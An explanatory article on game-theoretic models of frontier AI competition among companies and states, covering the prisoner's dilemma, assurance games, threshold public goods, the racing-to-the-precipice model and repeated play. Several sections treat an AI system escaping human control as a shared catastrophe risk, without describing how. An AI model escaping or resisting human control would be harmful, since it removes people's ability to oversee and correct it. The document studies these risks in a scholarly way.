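# Arms race, assurance game or threshold public good: models of competition in frontier AI

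## Players, payoffs and equilibrium in frontier AI competition

Frontier AI competition is the contest among companies and states to build the most capable artificial intelligence systems. A lead may bring profit, influence and military strength. The competitors also share a danger, because a system that escaped human control could harm everyone, and haste makes such a failure more likely. How fast each competitor should go therefore depends partly on how fast the others go. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on one another, supplies several models of such contests, which lead to different conclusions about what the competitors could achieve by agreement.

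### The competitors

A frontier developer is a company or state that builds AI systems at or near the current limit of capability. The leading companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, all American. The most important states are the United States and China. Both express concern about the technology but keep racing, as the Associated Press reported in *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model the contest with two states as players. They acknowledge that other powers exist, but argue that very few have the computing infrastructure and talent to build the most advanced systems.

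Developers of open-weight models are close behind the leaders. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who downloads them can run and modify the model. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap by how long ago a publicly available closed model first reached the open model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. *Open-weight models*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, put the average lag at four months in May 2026, and at six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October. The real gap may be longer, since the leading companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

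These followers complicate any bargain among the leaders. If the leaders stopped and the followers kept their pace, the followers would catch up within months. But they might slow down, because they would have less to extract from the leaders' models. The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found, in a joint report on Chinese models, that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American ones.

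### Prizes and shared losses

Companies compete mainly for the market. Users, data and talented staff gather around a leader, so the first company to reach advanced capabilities may capture the whole market, according to *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025). Investors have bet heavily on AI. Axios estimated in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* that roughly 40% of the stock market now depends on expectations for AI.

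States compete for supremacy over their rivals. Roussel and colleagues reduce the possibilities to three outcomes. A safe win is worth 1. A safe loss, in which a rival wins and nothing goes wrong, is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, or how much better it is to win safely than to see a rival win safely. The loser does as well as the winner when W = 0 and gets nothing when W = 1. In the third outcome, catastrophe, every state loses C, whoever caused it. C can exceed 1 because no strategic gain could offset the collapse of civilisation.

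These ingredients combine into a payoff, a number for how good a result is for one player. If two evenly matched states race with W = 1 and a 15% risk of catastrophe, each has a 42.5% chance of winning safely (half of 85%), so racing is worth 0.425 − 0.15C to each. With C = 1, the payoff is 0.275. With C = 3, it falls just below zero, so racing is worse than a safe defeat. Roussel and colleagues use the 15% figure for racing, based on surveys of experts that they concede are weak evidence.

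### The payoff table

In the simplest models, each player chooses between racing, which means developing as fast as possible, and restraint, which means developing more slowly than it could for the sake of safety. Two players can therefore produce four outcomes. A table lists the payoffs for each outcome, with player A's first in every cell.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 (R, R) | 1, 4 (S, T) |
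| **A races** | 4, 1 (T, S) | 2, 2 (P, P) |

In the standard notation, T (temptation) is a player's payoff for racing while the other holds back, R (reward) is the payoff for mutual restraint, P (punishment) is the payoff for mutual racing, and S (the "sucker's payoff") is the payoff for holding back while the other races. These numbers only need to rank the outcomes (*Prisoner's Dilemma*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1997). Replacing 4 with 400 would not change the argument below, which also doesn't require comparing A's 3 with B's 3.

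A player's best response is the choice with the highest payoff, given what the other player does. If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 4 by racing, so A's best response is to race. If B races, A gets 1 by holding back and 2 by racing, so racing is again the best response. A choice is dominant if it gives a player a higher payoff than the alternative whatever the other player does. In this table, racing is dominant for both players.

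A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own. Mutual restraint is not an equilibrium, because either player can raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by racing. If only one player races, the other can raise its payoff from 1 to 2 by racing too. Mutual racing is the only equilibrium, because a player that slowed down alone would drop from 2 to 1. Yet both players would prefer mutual restraint, which gives each of them 3. Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma, and it is the usual mathematical form of an arms race.

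People do not always follow the incentives that an equilibrium describes. In 1950 the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues play a game with this structure a hundred times. The pair did not settle into constant defection, which corresponds to racing in the AI case. John Nash, after whom the equilibrium is named, replied that their play over a hundred rounds did not show that defecting is irrational in a game played once.

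If T falls from 4 to 2.5 and the other payoffs stay the same, the best response to restraint becomes restraint, since 3 is more than 2.5, while the best response to racing is still to race. The lower T might reflect a belief that racing alone still endangers everyone, including the racer. Neither choice is now dominant, and the game has two equilibria, one in which both players hold back and one in which both race. Theorists call this an assurance game. Roussel and colleagues illustrate multiple equilibria with two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather sit together than apart. Once both are in the same shop, whichever it is, neither wants to leave.

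The ranking can also depend on the period over which payoffs are counted. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), the payoffs for a single round are T = 2.4, P = 2, R = 1 and S = 0.6. Racing is dominant here too, but P exceeds R, so players do better racing together than holding back together and a single round presents no dilemma. Over the whole game, however, unsafe play adds to the risk of losing everything. Two players who always play safe can expect 59 each, while two who never do can expect 68 each multiplied by their chance of avoiding that loss. Once the risk passes about 13%, the safe pair does better, even though unsafe play still has the higher payoff in every round.

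### Public goods, free riding and thresholds

A two-player payoff table cannot represent half a dozen developers, but the theory of public goods can. Economists call a good public if one person's use of it leaves no less for others and nobody can stop others from using it. National defence is the textbook example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*. A lower risk of AI catastrophe also fits the definition. A company that spends six extra months on testing protects its competitors as well as its customers, and it cannot charge the competitors for that protection.

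Free riding means enjoying such a good while leaving others to provide it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Free Rider Problem*, Cullity names three conditions that tempt people to do this: what I receive depends mainly on what others contribute, contributing leaves me worse off on balance, and my decision has little effect on theirs. The entry uses the term "constraint" for cases where people contribute by holding back, as with limits on pollution. Restraint in AI is such a case, but it is less clear that it meets the last condition, because a handful of developers who watch one another closely may well respond to what any one of them does.

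Suppose there are four developers, and each one that exercises restraint loses 1 unit but makes the world safer by an amount worth 0.4 to each of the four. One developer's restraint then gives the group a benefit of 1.6 for a loss of 1. The restrained developer gets only 0.4 of that benefit, so it is 0.6 worse off than if it had raced, whatever the other three do. If all four race for this reason, each ends with 0, whereas each would have had 0.6 if all had exercised restraint.

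A threshold changes the incentives. Suppose that restraint achieves nothing until three of the four developers hold back, and that it then spares all four a loss of 5. If exactly two others hold back, a developer does better by joining them, because it gives up 1 to avoid a loss of 5. If fewer than two others hold back, its restraint achieves nothing. If all three others hold back, it can race without bringing on the loss, so one developer can still free-ride. Only a threshold of four would prevent this, but then a single refusal would make the others' restraint useless.

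In a threshold public-goods game, a group secures a shared benefit, or avoids a shared loss, only if its total contribution reaches a set level. The standard free-rider argument does not apply to such games. An older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on free riding sets these "tipping" cases aside and covers goods that grow steadily as people contribute.

### Why the choice of model matters

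Suppose Washington and Beijing both say they would welcome a joint slowdown. If they are in an arms race, each will gain by cheating, so the agreement needs inspectors and penalties. If they are in an assurance game, each wants to comply as long as the other does, so each needs good evidence that the other is holding back. If the danger begins at a threshold, they most urgently need to find out where it lies, because each can see the point of its own restraint only when it knows that their combined restraint will be enough.

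*Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (Barrett, 2013) draws this contrast for climate change. When countries know the threshold for catastrophe, and the loss from crossing it far exceeds the cost of avoiding it, a treaty only has to coordinate them, and "nature herself enforces" it. When they are unsure where the threshold lies, the need for enforcement normally returns. In lecture slides on climate negotiations, Barrett added that it matters which situation countries are in because the international system is very bad at enforcement and very good at coordination. Governments that mistake an assurance game for an arms race may give up on an agreement that would have held, while those that make the opposite mistake may trust a rival who gains by cheating, and end up with the payoff S.

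Public facts often don't settle which game developers are playing. Reporting on the calls for a slowdown in the summer of 2026, Axios described the companies' position as "the classic prisoner's dilemma" because AI may be safer if everyone slows down together, but whoever slows alone risks defeat. This implies that R is greater than P and P is greater than S. Both inequalities hold in the table above, and still hold after T drops to 2.5. The situation is a prisoner's dilemma only if a developer would also rather race alone than join the others in holding back. *The Tragedy of Productivity* makes this claim, arguing that a developer whose competitors hold back gains a decisive advantage by accelerating. Much of the disagreement about AI races is over whether this is true.

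### Beliefs about payoffs, and players in different games

*A Theory of International AI Coordination* (2018) bases payoffs on each state's perceptions, because players act on the payoffs they believe they face. Each payoff is the benefit a state expects from AI minus the harm it expects, with each weighted by how likely the state thinks it is. Two states can therefore value the same outcome differently. In one worked example, state A values racing alone at 7.6 and state B values it at 9, but they are in the same game because they rank the four outcomes in the same order.

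Players can end up racing because they misjudge each other's rankings of the outcomes. Plous (1985), in *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, used survey data from the US Senate to argue that the nuclear arms race was a "perceptual dilemma", in which the superpowers saw different payoff tables and neither table was accurate. On this account, each side liked mutual disarmament best but wrongly believed that the other would most like to arm alone. If both players have the payoffs in the table with T = 2.5, but each believes that the other's T is 4, each expects the other to race. Both then race, because each prefers 2 to 1. Plous had to rely on stand-ins for the Soviet leadership, so his evidence is weaker for Soviet preferences than for American ones.

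Players' actual payoffs may also differ. A single developer whose dominant strategy is to race can draw in a rival that has no such strategy, provided the rival knows this and would rather race than be left behind. A government can lower T for companies on its territory by fining them, but no higher authority can do the same to governments.

An open-weight developer may be competing for wide adoption rather than for the lead. Three days after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026, it had to stop taking new subscribers because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Giving away the weights lets other organisations run the model on their own machines, as Krywko (2026) points out in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. This spreads the model much further than Moonshot could alone. The House Homeland Security Committee also sees a deliberate Chinese state effort to make other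 countries dependent on such models. A developer that wants wide adoption can do well from third place, and it might benefit if the leaders slowed down while it carried on.

Which game, then, are the frontier developers and their governments in, and what agreement to hold back could they actually keep?

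## The arms race model

The arms race model is the prisoner's dilemma introduced above, with payoffs in the order T > R > P > S. Each player does better by racing, whatever the rival does, but both would be better off if both held back than if both raced. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a commercial version, in which a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious competitor.

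If R and P change places, the order becomes T > P > R > S, which game theorists call Deadlock. Both players still race, but each now prefers a mutual race to mutual restraint. A government might have these payoffs if it thought the danger was small and expected fast development to bring growth and military strength whatever its rivals did. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, each round taken by itself is a Deadlock.

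The prisoner's dilemma and Deadlock both produce a race, so an observer cannot tell from the race alone which game developers are playing. Developers in a prisoner's dilemma would accept a limit on everyone if somebody could enforce it, but those in Deadlock would reject even a perfectly enforced limit, so diplomats have nothing to coordinate.

### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the founding model of AI racing. Each of n teams picks a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety), rather than choosing between racing and restraint. Each team also has a capability c, a random number between 0 and some maximum µ. A team's score is c − s, so precautions lower it, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability s, the winner's safety level, and causes a disaster with probability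 1 − s.

A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the level of enmity. Enmity plays the same role as the winner's advantage W in the model by Roussel and colleagues. A team does not mind who wins when e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

The maximum capability, µ, measures how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. Dropping all precautions adds one point to a team's score. If capabilities range up to 10, that point rarely changes the winner, but if they range only up to 0.5, it can always change the winner.

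Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same safety level, s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s − s(1 − e), or se, so the expected gain is εse/µ. The expected loss is ε/n, because the cut hurts the team only if it would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, which happens at s = µ/(en). If µ is at least en, they take full precautions.

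With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 1, the equilibrium safety level is 0.5. Each team wins half the time and succeeds in half of those cases, for an expected payoff of 0.25. If both took full precautions, each would get 0.5, but either team could then do better by cutting safety by a small amount ε. The cut would add about ε to its expected payoff by raising its chance of winning, and subtract only about ε/2 by raising the risk of disaster. As in the prisoner's dilemma, each team's incentives lead to an outcome that is worse for both.

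The formula also shows why extra teams add to the danger. A team's gain from a small cut in safety does not depend on how many rivals it has, but it has less to lose when there are more of them, because a team with many rivals would probably not have won anyway. With five teams instead of two, the safety level in the example falls from 0.5 to 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%.

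### What teams know about each other

If each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', weak teams take risks with safety, while strong teams can be more careful. A team with capability x chooses a safety level of s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. The danger is greatest when the winner is weak, which happens only when all the other teams are weaker still.

If all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level depends on its lead over the second team, Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team must cut its own safety below s − Δ. It has no reason to do this if winning at that safety level is worth no more than the s(1 − e) it gets by losing. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of at most Δ/e without being overtaken. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader's AI has a 70% chance of causing a disaster.

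The table applies the formulas from Armstrong and colleagues to the case where e = 1 and µ = 2.

| Chance of disaster | Capabilities unknown | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The race is safest when teams cannot tell whether they are ahead or behind, because they then have no special reason to gamble. A team that learns it is weak has such a reason, and so does one that learns a rival is close behind.

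Neither result always holds. When teams know only their own capability and µ is large, more teams can make the race safer, because the most capable of many teams is less likely to be weak. With e = 1 and µ = 10, the risk is 1.3% for two teams and 0.5% for five. Learning the other team's capability can also lower the risk. When e and µ are both 0.5, two teams face a 78% risk if they know only their own capability, 67% if they know both, and 50% if they know neither.

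Nobody can measure µ or e for real developers, so these percentages illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. The result about information covers only what teams know about capability before they make a one-time choice. It does not cover inspections that would let them respond to a rival's conduct, and Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can get in the way of the trust an agreement needs.

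### Adding luck and market structure

In the founding model, the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) models a race between two states in which luck also matters. A parameter m, the decisiveness of the race, sets how reliably a higher score leads to victory. With m = 1, a state whose score is 0.1 higher than its rival's wins 52.5% of the time. With m = 10 it wins 73% of the time, and with m = 50 it almost always wins. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the one by Armstrong and colleagues.

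Risk generally rises with decisiveness, because states gain little from cutting corners if the result is mostly luck. Luck also changes the finding about information. When states learn each other's capabilities, they may discover that they are far apart and relax, or that they are close and cut safety sharply. Emery-Xu and colleagues show that the second effect outweighs the first only in highly decisive races. In one case they plot, this happens above m = 6, where a state with a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time. Below m = 6, states are safer if they know each other's capabilities than if each knows only its own. Knowing nobody's capabilities is still at least as safe as knowing only one's own.

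Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate decisiveness with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing key results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more certain how to build a bomb, and the Americans prioritized speed. The example fits the model, but the United States had also entered the war by then, which would have raised the stakes on its own.

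An extension of the model drops the assumption that only the winner's safety counts. If the loser runs dangerous tests too, the race creates a free-rider problem. Both states take fewer precautions, because each bears the full burden of its own precautions but now controls only part of the risk.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models how market structure affects the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across a wide range of mental work. Competing firms split limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are divided among more firms, the industry shifts towards speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster when it arrives.

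Above a critical market size, firms go on racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. In an account from her policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. Giving every firm more resources always speeds up AGI, but the effect on the risk of disaster reverses at the same critical size. Where there are few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer, so a limit on computing power could do harm.

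In this model, a single firm may also be able to improve the outcome. If it can credibly commit to a slower and safer path, its competitors slow down too, and all of them may gain. They slow down because each firm chooses how fast to go, and a firm needs less speed when its rivals are slower. This could not happen in a strict prisoner's dilemma, where the best response to restraint is to race.

### Sabotage between states

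States can also hold each other back by force or stealth. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the United States and China for RAND, an American research organisation. He starts with a prisoner's dilemma played once. Cooperation would give the most economic growth, but each side's dominant choice is to sabotage the other, so the equilibrium is mutual sabotage.

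Root then makes the game more realistic by adding, in turn, "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, repeated play, and the option of a pre-emptive strike. Each addition strengthens the incentive to compete and makes the situation less stable. He finds conditions in which the two countries might cooperate to stop the technology spreading only when he includes dangers that build up over time and threaten both, such as misuse or loss of control.

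His result on repetition is surprising, because game theorists usually regard repeated play as the main way out of a prisoner's dilemma.

### How repetition can rescue restraint

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), also from RAND, gives the standard argument about repeated play. If both players know which round is the last, repetition does not stop them from racing. Nobody can punish a breach in the final round, so both race. That leaves no reward for restraint in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. If the game has no known end, however, players who care enough about the future can deter each other from racing.

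Suppose T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, and both players follow grim trigger, which means they hold back until somebody races and then race forever. Let the discount factor δ be the present value of one unit of payoff in the next round. A patient player has a δ close to 1.

Holding back forever is worth R/(1 − δ), which is 3/(1 − δ). A player that breaks the agreement gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Restraint is at least as good when

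δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

At δ = 0.9, restraint is worth 30 and a breach 14. At δ = 0.3, restraint is worth about 4.3 and a breach about 5.4, so the threat does not deter a breach. Players must be more patient when the temptation is larger. With T = 11, δ would have to be at least 0.8 for the threat to work.

As Abraham and colleagues stress, the threat of punishment also fails if the other side doesn't detect the breach. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find in *Racing to Ruin* that endless racing can become self-enforcing when detection is very slow.

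### Why a decisive finish weakens the threat

The calculation assumes that there will always be another round, but an AI race may end with one developer winning decisively or with a disaster that ruins everyone. If players have a discount factor of 0.9 and the race has a 50% chance of continuing after each round, a payoff in the next round is worth 0.45 of one today (0.9 × 0.5). That is below the 0.5 needed, so even patient players would break the agreement.

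A valuable prize for reaching AGI first makes restraint harder to sustain, because a country that breaches may win it outright. In the repeated model by Abraham and colleagues, each round ends without AGI with probability p, and the race then continues. In an example with the same round-by-round payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, reaching AGI first is worth 100 and reaching it second is worth nothing. Racing against a restrained rival raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 70%, and both countries lose 10 when AGI arrives if either was racing. Grim trigger then sustains restraint only if p is above 50%. If the prize is worth 400, p must be above about 81%. Restraint is therefore hardest to sustain when both sides believe that AGI is near.

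A decisive winner also has no punishment to fear. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) describes a race in which the first developer to reach AGI dominates every military and economic field and the runner-up gets almost nothing. A loser in that position can hardly threaten to race in the next round.

A developer that has fallen too far behind cannot credibly threaten to catch up, even before the race ends. Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* explores a way around this problem, in which the leader shares some technical discoveries and the laggard gives up one dangerous kind of technology in return. Because the laggard keeps learning, it could resume the race if the leader broke the deal. When the prize is large, however, the deal works only if the gap between the two is neither too big nor too small.

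Laboratory evidence is mixed on whether threats can sustain restraint. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, participants responded to what their opponent had just done, as any strategy of threats requires. But those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, so a gap between players may itself undermine restraint.

### Is an unsafe win worth having?

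The main objection to the arms race model is that it assumes T > R, meaning that winning by racing is worth more than shared restraint, even allowing for the chance that the winner's own AI causes a catastrophe. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, whether this is true depends heavily on enmity (e). At e = 1, a team would prefer any chance of a safe win to a rival's victory. At e = 0.2, a rival's safe AI is worth 0.8 to the team, so it would want to win instead only if its own AI had more than an 80% chance of being safe.

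Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that racing is not in the racers' own interest, partly because it reduces the value of the prize. Each generation of AI systems can help with safety research until a stronger one replaces it. If racing doubles the pace, each generation has half as long to help, so developers reach the next one having made less progress on safety. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a forum essay, accepts the model for the nuclear arms race but rejects it for AI. Abraham and colleagues allow for both possibilities, since their dilemma becomes an assurance game once the shared losses from racing exceed the expected gain.

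Defenders of the model can reply that players act on what they believe, and that many decision-makers believe the prize is worth the risk. Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever led in AI would be "the ruler of the world". Google co-founder Sergey Brin urged the company's AI staff to work 60-hour weeks to win the race to AGI. Not everyone has to think this way. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that even responsible developers will probably disagree about what is safe, and the least cautious may decide the outcome for all.

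Statements like Putin's and Brin's show that powerful people think the prize is enormous, but not what risk of catastrophe they would accept to get it, and T > R depends on that. Dziuda's explanation of why firms race for a prize with negative expected value applies to a firm whose rivals are already racing. It therefore supports P > S, which also holds in an assurance game, but gives a firm no reason to start racing if all its rivals are holding back.

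## The assurance game

In an assurance game, a developer prefers to hold back if its rival holds back (R > T), but to race if its rival races (P > S). Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria, but both players prefer mutual restraint because R > P. Game theorists often call this a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag together, but one who tries alone goes hungry, while either can catch a hare alone.

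Chicken has a different payoff order, T > R > S > P. Two drivers speed towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve, but a crash is the worst result for both. The best response to racing is to yield, so in each of the two stable outcomes one player races and the other yields. A government in Chicken would concede the AI race rather than share a catastrophe, which gives its rival a reason to look reckless. In an assurance game, looking reckless only frightens the other player into racing.

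### How sure each player must be

Suppose R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 0, and player A thinks that B will hold back with probability q. Restraint is worth 4q to A, and racing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + q. Restraint pays only if q is at least two-thirds. In general, the confidence a player needs is

q = (P − S) / [(R − T) + (P − S)].

A player loses P − S by holding back against a rival that races, and R − T by racing against a rival that holds back.

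If A has no idea what B will do and sets q at one half, A's expected payoff is 2 from restraint and 2.5 from racing. Mutual racing is therefore risk-dominant, which in a symmetric game like this means that racing is the better choice against a rival equally likely to do either. It is the safer equilibrium, although it gives each player 2 instead of 4. Doubt can also lead both players to race when both want restraint. If A is only 60% sure that B will show restraint, A races, and if B suspects this, B races too.

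Changing the payoffs can weaken this pull. If a developer that held back alone could quickly catch up, S might rise from 0 to 1.5, which would lower the confidence needed from two-thirds to one-third.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race between states to build superintelligence is an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. Superintelligence means AI that vastly exceeds human performance across nearly all cognitive tasks. They start from two premises that advocates of racing need: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, enough to defeat even a nuclear deterrent, and that states understand this and put their own survival first. They derive three dangers from these premises.

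One is war, because a state about to lose its deterrent has reason to attack its rival's data centres and chip plants before the rival finishes. The United States could escape this danger only if its adversaries had not grasped the stakes, did not know about the project, or expected to win. But if they had not grasped the stakes, there would be no race, and a project of this size would be very hard to hide. If they expected to win, the race would be so close that the United States would have no lead to use for safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

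Another danger is loss of control. An advantage is likely to be decisive only if capabilities jump too fast for rivals to keep up, and such a jump leaves little time to work out how to control the system. Finally, whoever controlled the system would have the same decisive advantage over their fellow citizens, so an American victory could end the democracy that the race was supposed to protect.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that each state would hold back if it believed the other would. Their illustrative payoffs are R = 10, T = 2, P = 1 and S = 0 (their table lists the second player's payoff first). By the formula above, a state with these payoffs does better by holding back if it thinks the chance that its rival will hold back is above about 11%. This fits their claim that inspections could be "far from perfect" and still support an agreement.

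In another of their examples, by contrast, the United States chooses to build superintelligence. It sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds and a 20% chance that China will build if it does not, and it considers these outcomes equally bad. It would hold back only if it put the chance of China building below 10%, which means being more than 90% sure of Chinese restraint.

Katzke and Futerman also say that states need less confidence as the gap between the two equilibria, R − P, widens. But that gap does not appear in the formula. With R = 10, T = 9, P = 1 and S = −9, the gap is the same as in their table, yet each state must be 91% sure that the other will hold back. The confidence needed depends heavily on how bad it is to be the only one holding back, and by their own premises, being at a rival's mercy is as bad as any outcome can be.

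The premise that states want only to survive also matters, because a state that wants dominance as well has a higher T. Katzke and Futerman quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wants democracies to achieve "robust military superiority" through AI. They quote him to show why China and Russia would feel threatened, but his statement also suggests that some Americans want more than survival.

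Their argument covers only superintelligence projects. They think a treaty on AI in general is unlikely to succeed, because AI's military and civilian uses are nearly indistinguishable. They argue that a superintelligence project should stand out because of its enormous data centres, though less so if developers learn to spread training across many sites or to train with far less computing power.

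### Grace's three races

Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, compares three games with simple rules. Each player owns ten units of wealth and can build or not build, and building costs one unit. In the ordinary arms race, a player that builds alone takes everything the other has. In the "suicide race", any building destroys everything. In the "safety-or-suicide race", any building brings a 50% chance of destruction, and if the players survive, the arms race rules apply. Her rules give these payoffs, with building as racing:

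| Game | R | T | P | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms race | 0 | 9 | −1 | −10 |
| Suicide race | 0 | −11 | −11 | −10 |
| Safety-or-suicide race | 0 | −1 | −6 | −10 |

The first game is a prisoner's dilemma. In the second, restraint is best whatever the other player does. The third is a demanding assurance game, because each player must be 80% sure of the other's restraint before choosing restraint too. Under these rules, the players face an assurance game whenever the chance of destruction is between 45% and 90%. When that chance is 60%, each player needs to be only 50% sure.

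Few experts are that pessimistic. Grace cites a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 5–10%. A player with that estimate and these payoffs would be in an arms race. She replies that the numbers are made up, and that the loss from extinction would be far more than ten times the cost of building the AI.

Grace also reports other people's objections. The blogger Scott Alexander worried that a campaign to slow AI would mainly slow the United States and the most careful companies, leaving them with the payoff S. Friends told her that even if a race will probably kill everyone, it still matters who wins, because the whole future is at stake if people survive.

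She tested this last objection in a spreadsheet model in which players divide their effort between safety and speed. In one case, unaligned AI has a 7% chance of causing doom, and the rival puts everything into speed. A player that does the same has a 50% chance of winning, while a player that puts everything into safety has no chance. Full safety is still the player's best choice, because half the value of its safety work passes to the rival, who then wins with a much safer system. Since full safety is best even against a rival that races, this is not an assurance game. The result depends on the rival using the safety research, which Grace's friends doubted would happen, and she calls the models "flawed in many ways".

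### How bad is catastrophe compared with defeat?

The forum essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* shows which quantity decides the matter. Let a safe win be worth 1, a rival's safe win −1, and mutual restraint 0. If anyone builds superintelligence, the winner loses control of it with probability p, and both sides then get −k, so k measures how many times worse catastrophe is than winning is good. When both race, each is equally likely to win. The payoffs are

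- R = 0
- T = (1 − p) − kp
- P = −kp
- S = −(1 − p) − kp.

Unless catastrophe is certain, P is greater than S, and the game is an assurance game if T is below zero, which happens when p > 1/(k + 1). The risk of catastrophe must therefore exceed 50% if catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

The essay replies to Hunter Ash, who argued on social media that AI cannot be controlled the way nuclear weapons are. A country can build a nuclear weapon without firing it, but those who fear superintelligence believe that building it is the same as firing it, so the loser never gets to retaliate. Ash concluded that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". The formula gives 50% only when k = 1. The essay treats k = 9 as a conservative value and notes that Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10% or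 more.

Crossing the boundary makes restraint an equilibrium but does not make it easy to reach. In this model, a player must be at least (1 − p)/(kp) confident that the other will show restraint. With k = 9 and a risk p of 11%, just over the boundary, each side must be 90% sure. At a risk of 20%, the required confidence falls to 44%.

Ash's fear of losing also matters more than the essay suggests. It cannot turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, as the essay correctly says, because the payoff for losing affects neither R nor T. But it lowers S. If a rival's safe win is worth −5 to Ash instead of −1, the confidence needed at a risk of 20% rises from 44% to 71%.

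A reader objected in the comments that winning might be at least as good as catastrophe would be bad, since the winner could use the resources of the universe for its own ends. A leader might also think that getting AI soon would let them live almost forever instead of dying of old age. Either would lower k and so raise the risk needed for an assurance game. The essay's author replied that government decision-makers are not thinking about life extension, but the heads of AI companies might be. If so, companies could be in a prisoner's dilemma while their governments are in an assurance game.

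The same reader thought a victorious rival was unlikely to wipe out the loser, and that most of the loser's values would probably survive if the two sides shared many values. That would make defeat less frightening, so players would need less confidence to hold back. But the author pointed out that if losing is less bad than winning is good, the game becomes a Deadlock when the risk is very low, and both sides prefer a mutual race to mutual restraint.

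### Can players talk their way to restraint?

The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that in some assurance games, players cannot gain confidence in each other by promising to hold back. His example has R = 9, T = 8, P = 7 and S = 0. A player who intends to race gets 8 if the other holds back and 7 if the other races, so it gains by promising restraint, just as a player who intends to hold back does. Since both would make the same promise, the listener learns nothing from it. The argument persuaded John Harsanyi, who had helped to develop the theory of risk dominance, to rely on that criterion alone when predicting which equilibrium players will reach.

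The economists Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin suspected that talk would work anyway. A player who expects to be believed does best to keep the promise, because keeping it yields 9 and breaking it yields 8. *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?* (Ellingsen and Östling, 2009) builds on this idea. If some listeners take promises at face value, a sender who thinks one step further will promise restraint and keep the promise.

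Aumann's condition is T > P, meaning that a racer is better off if its rival holds back. All three AI models above satisfy it.

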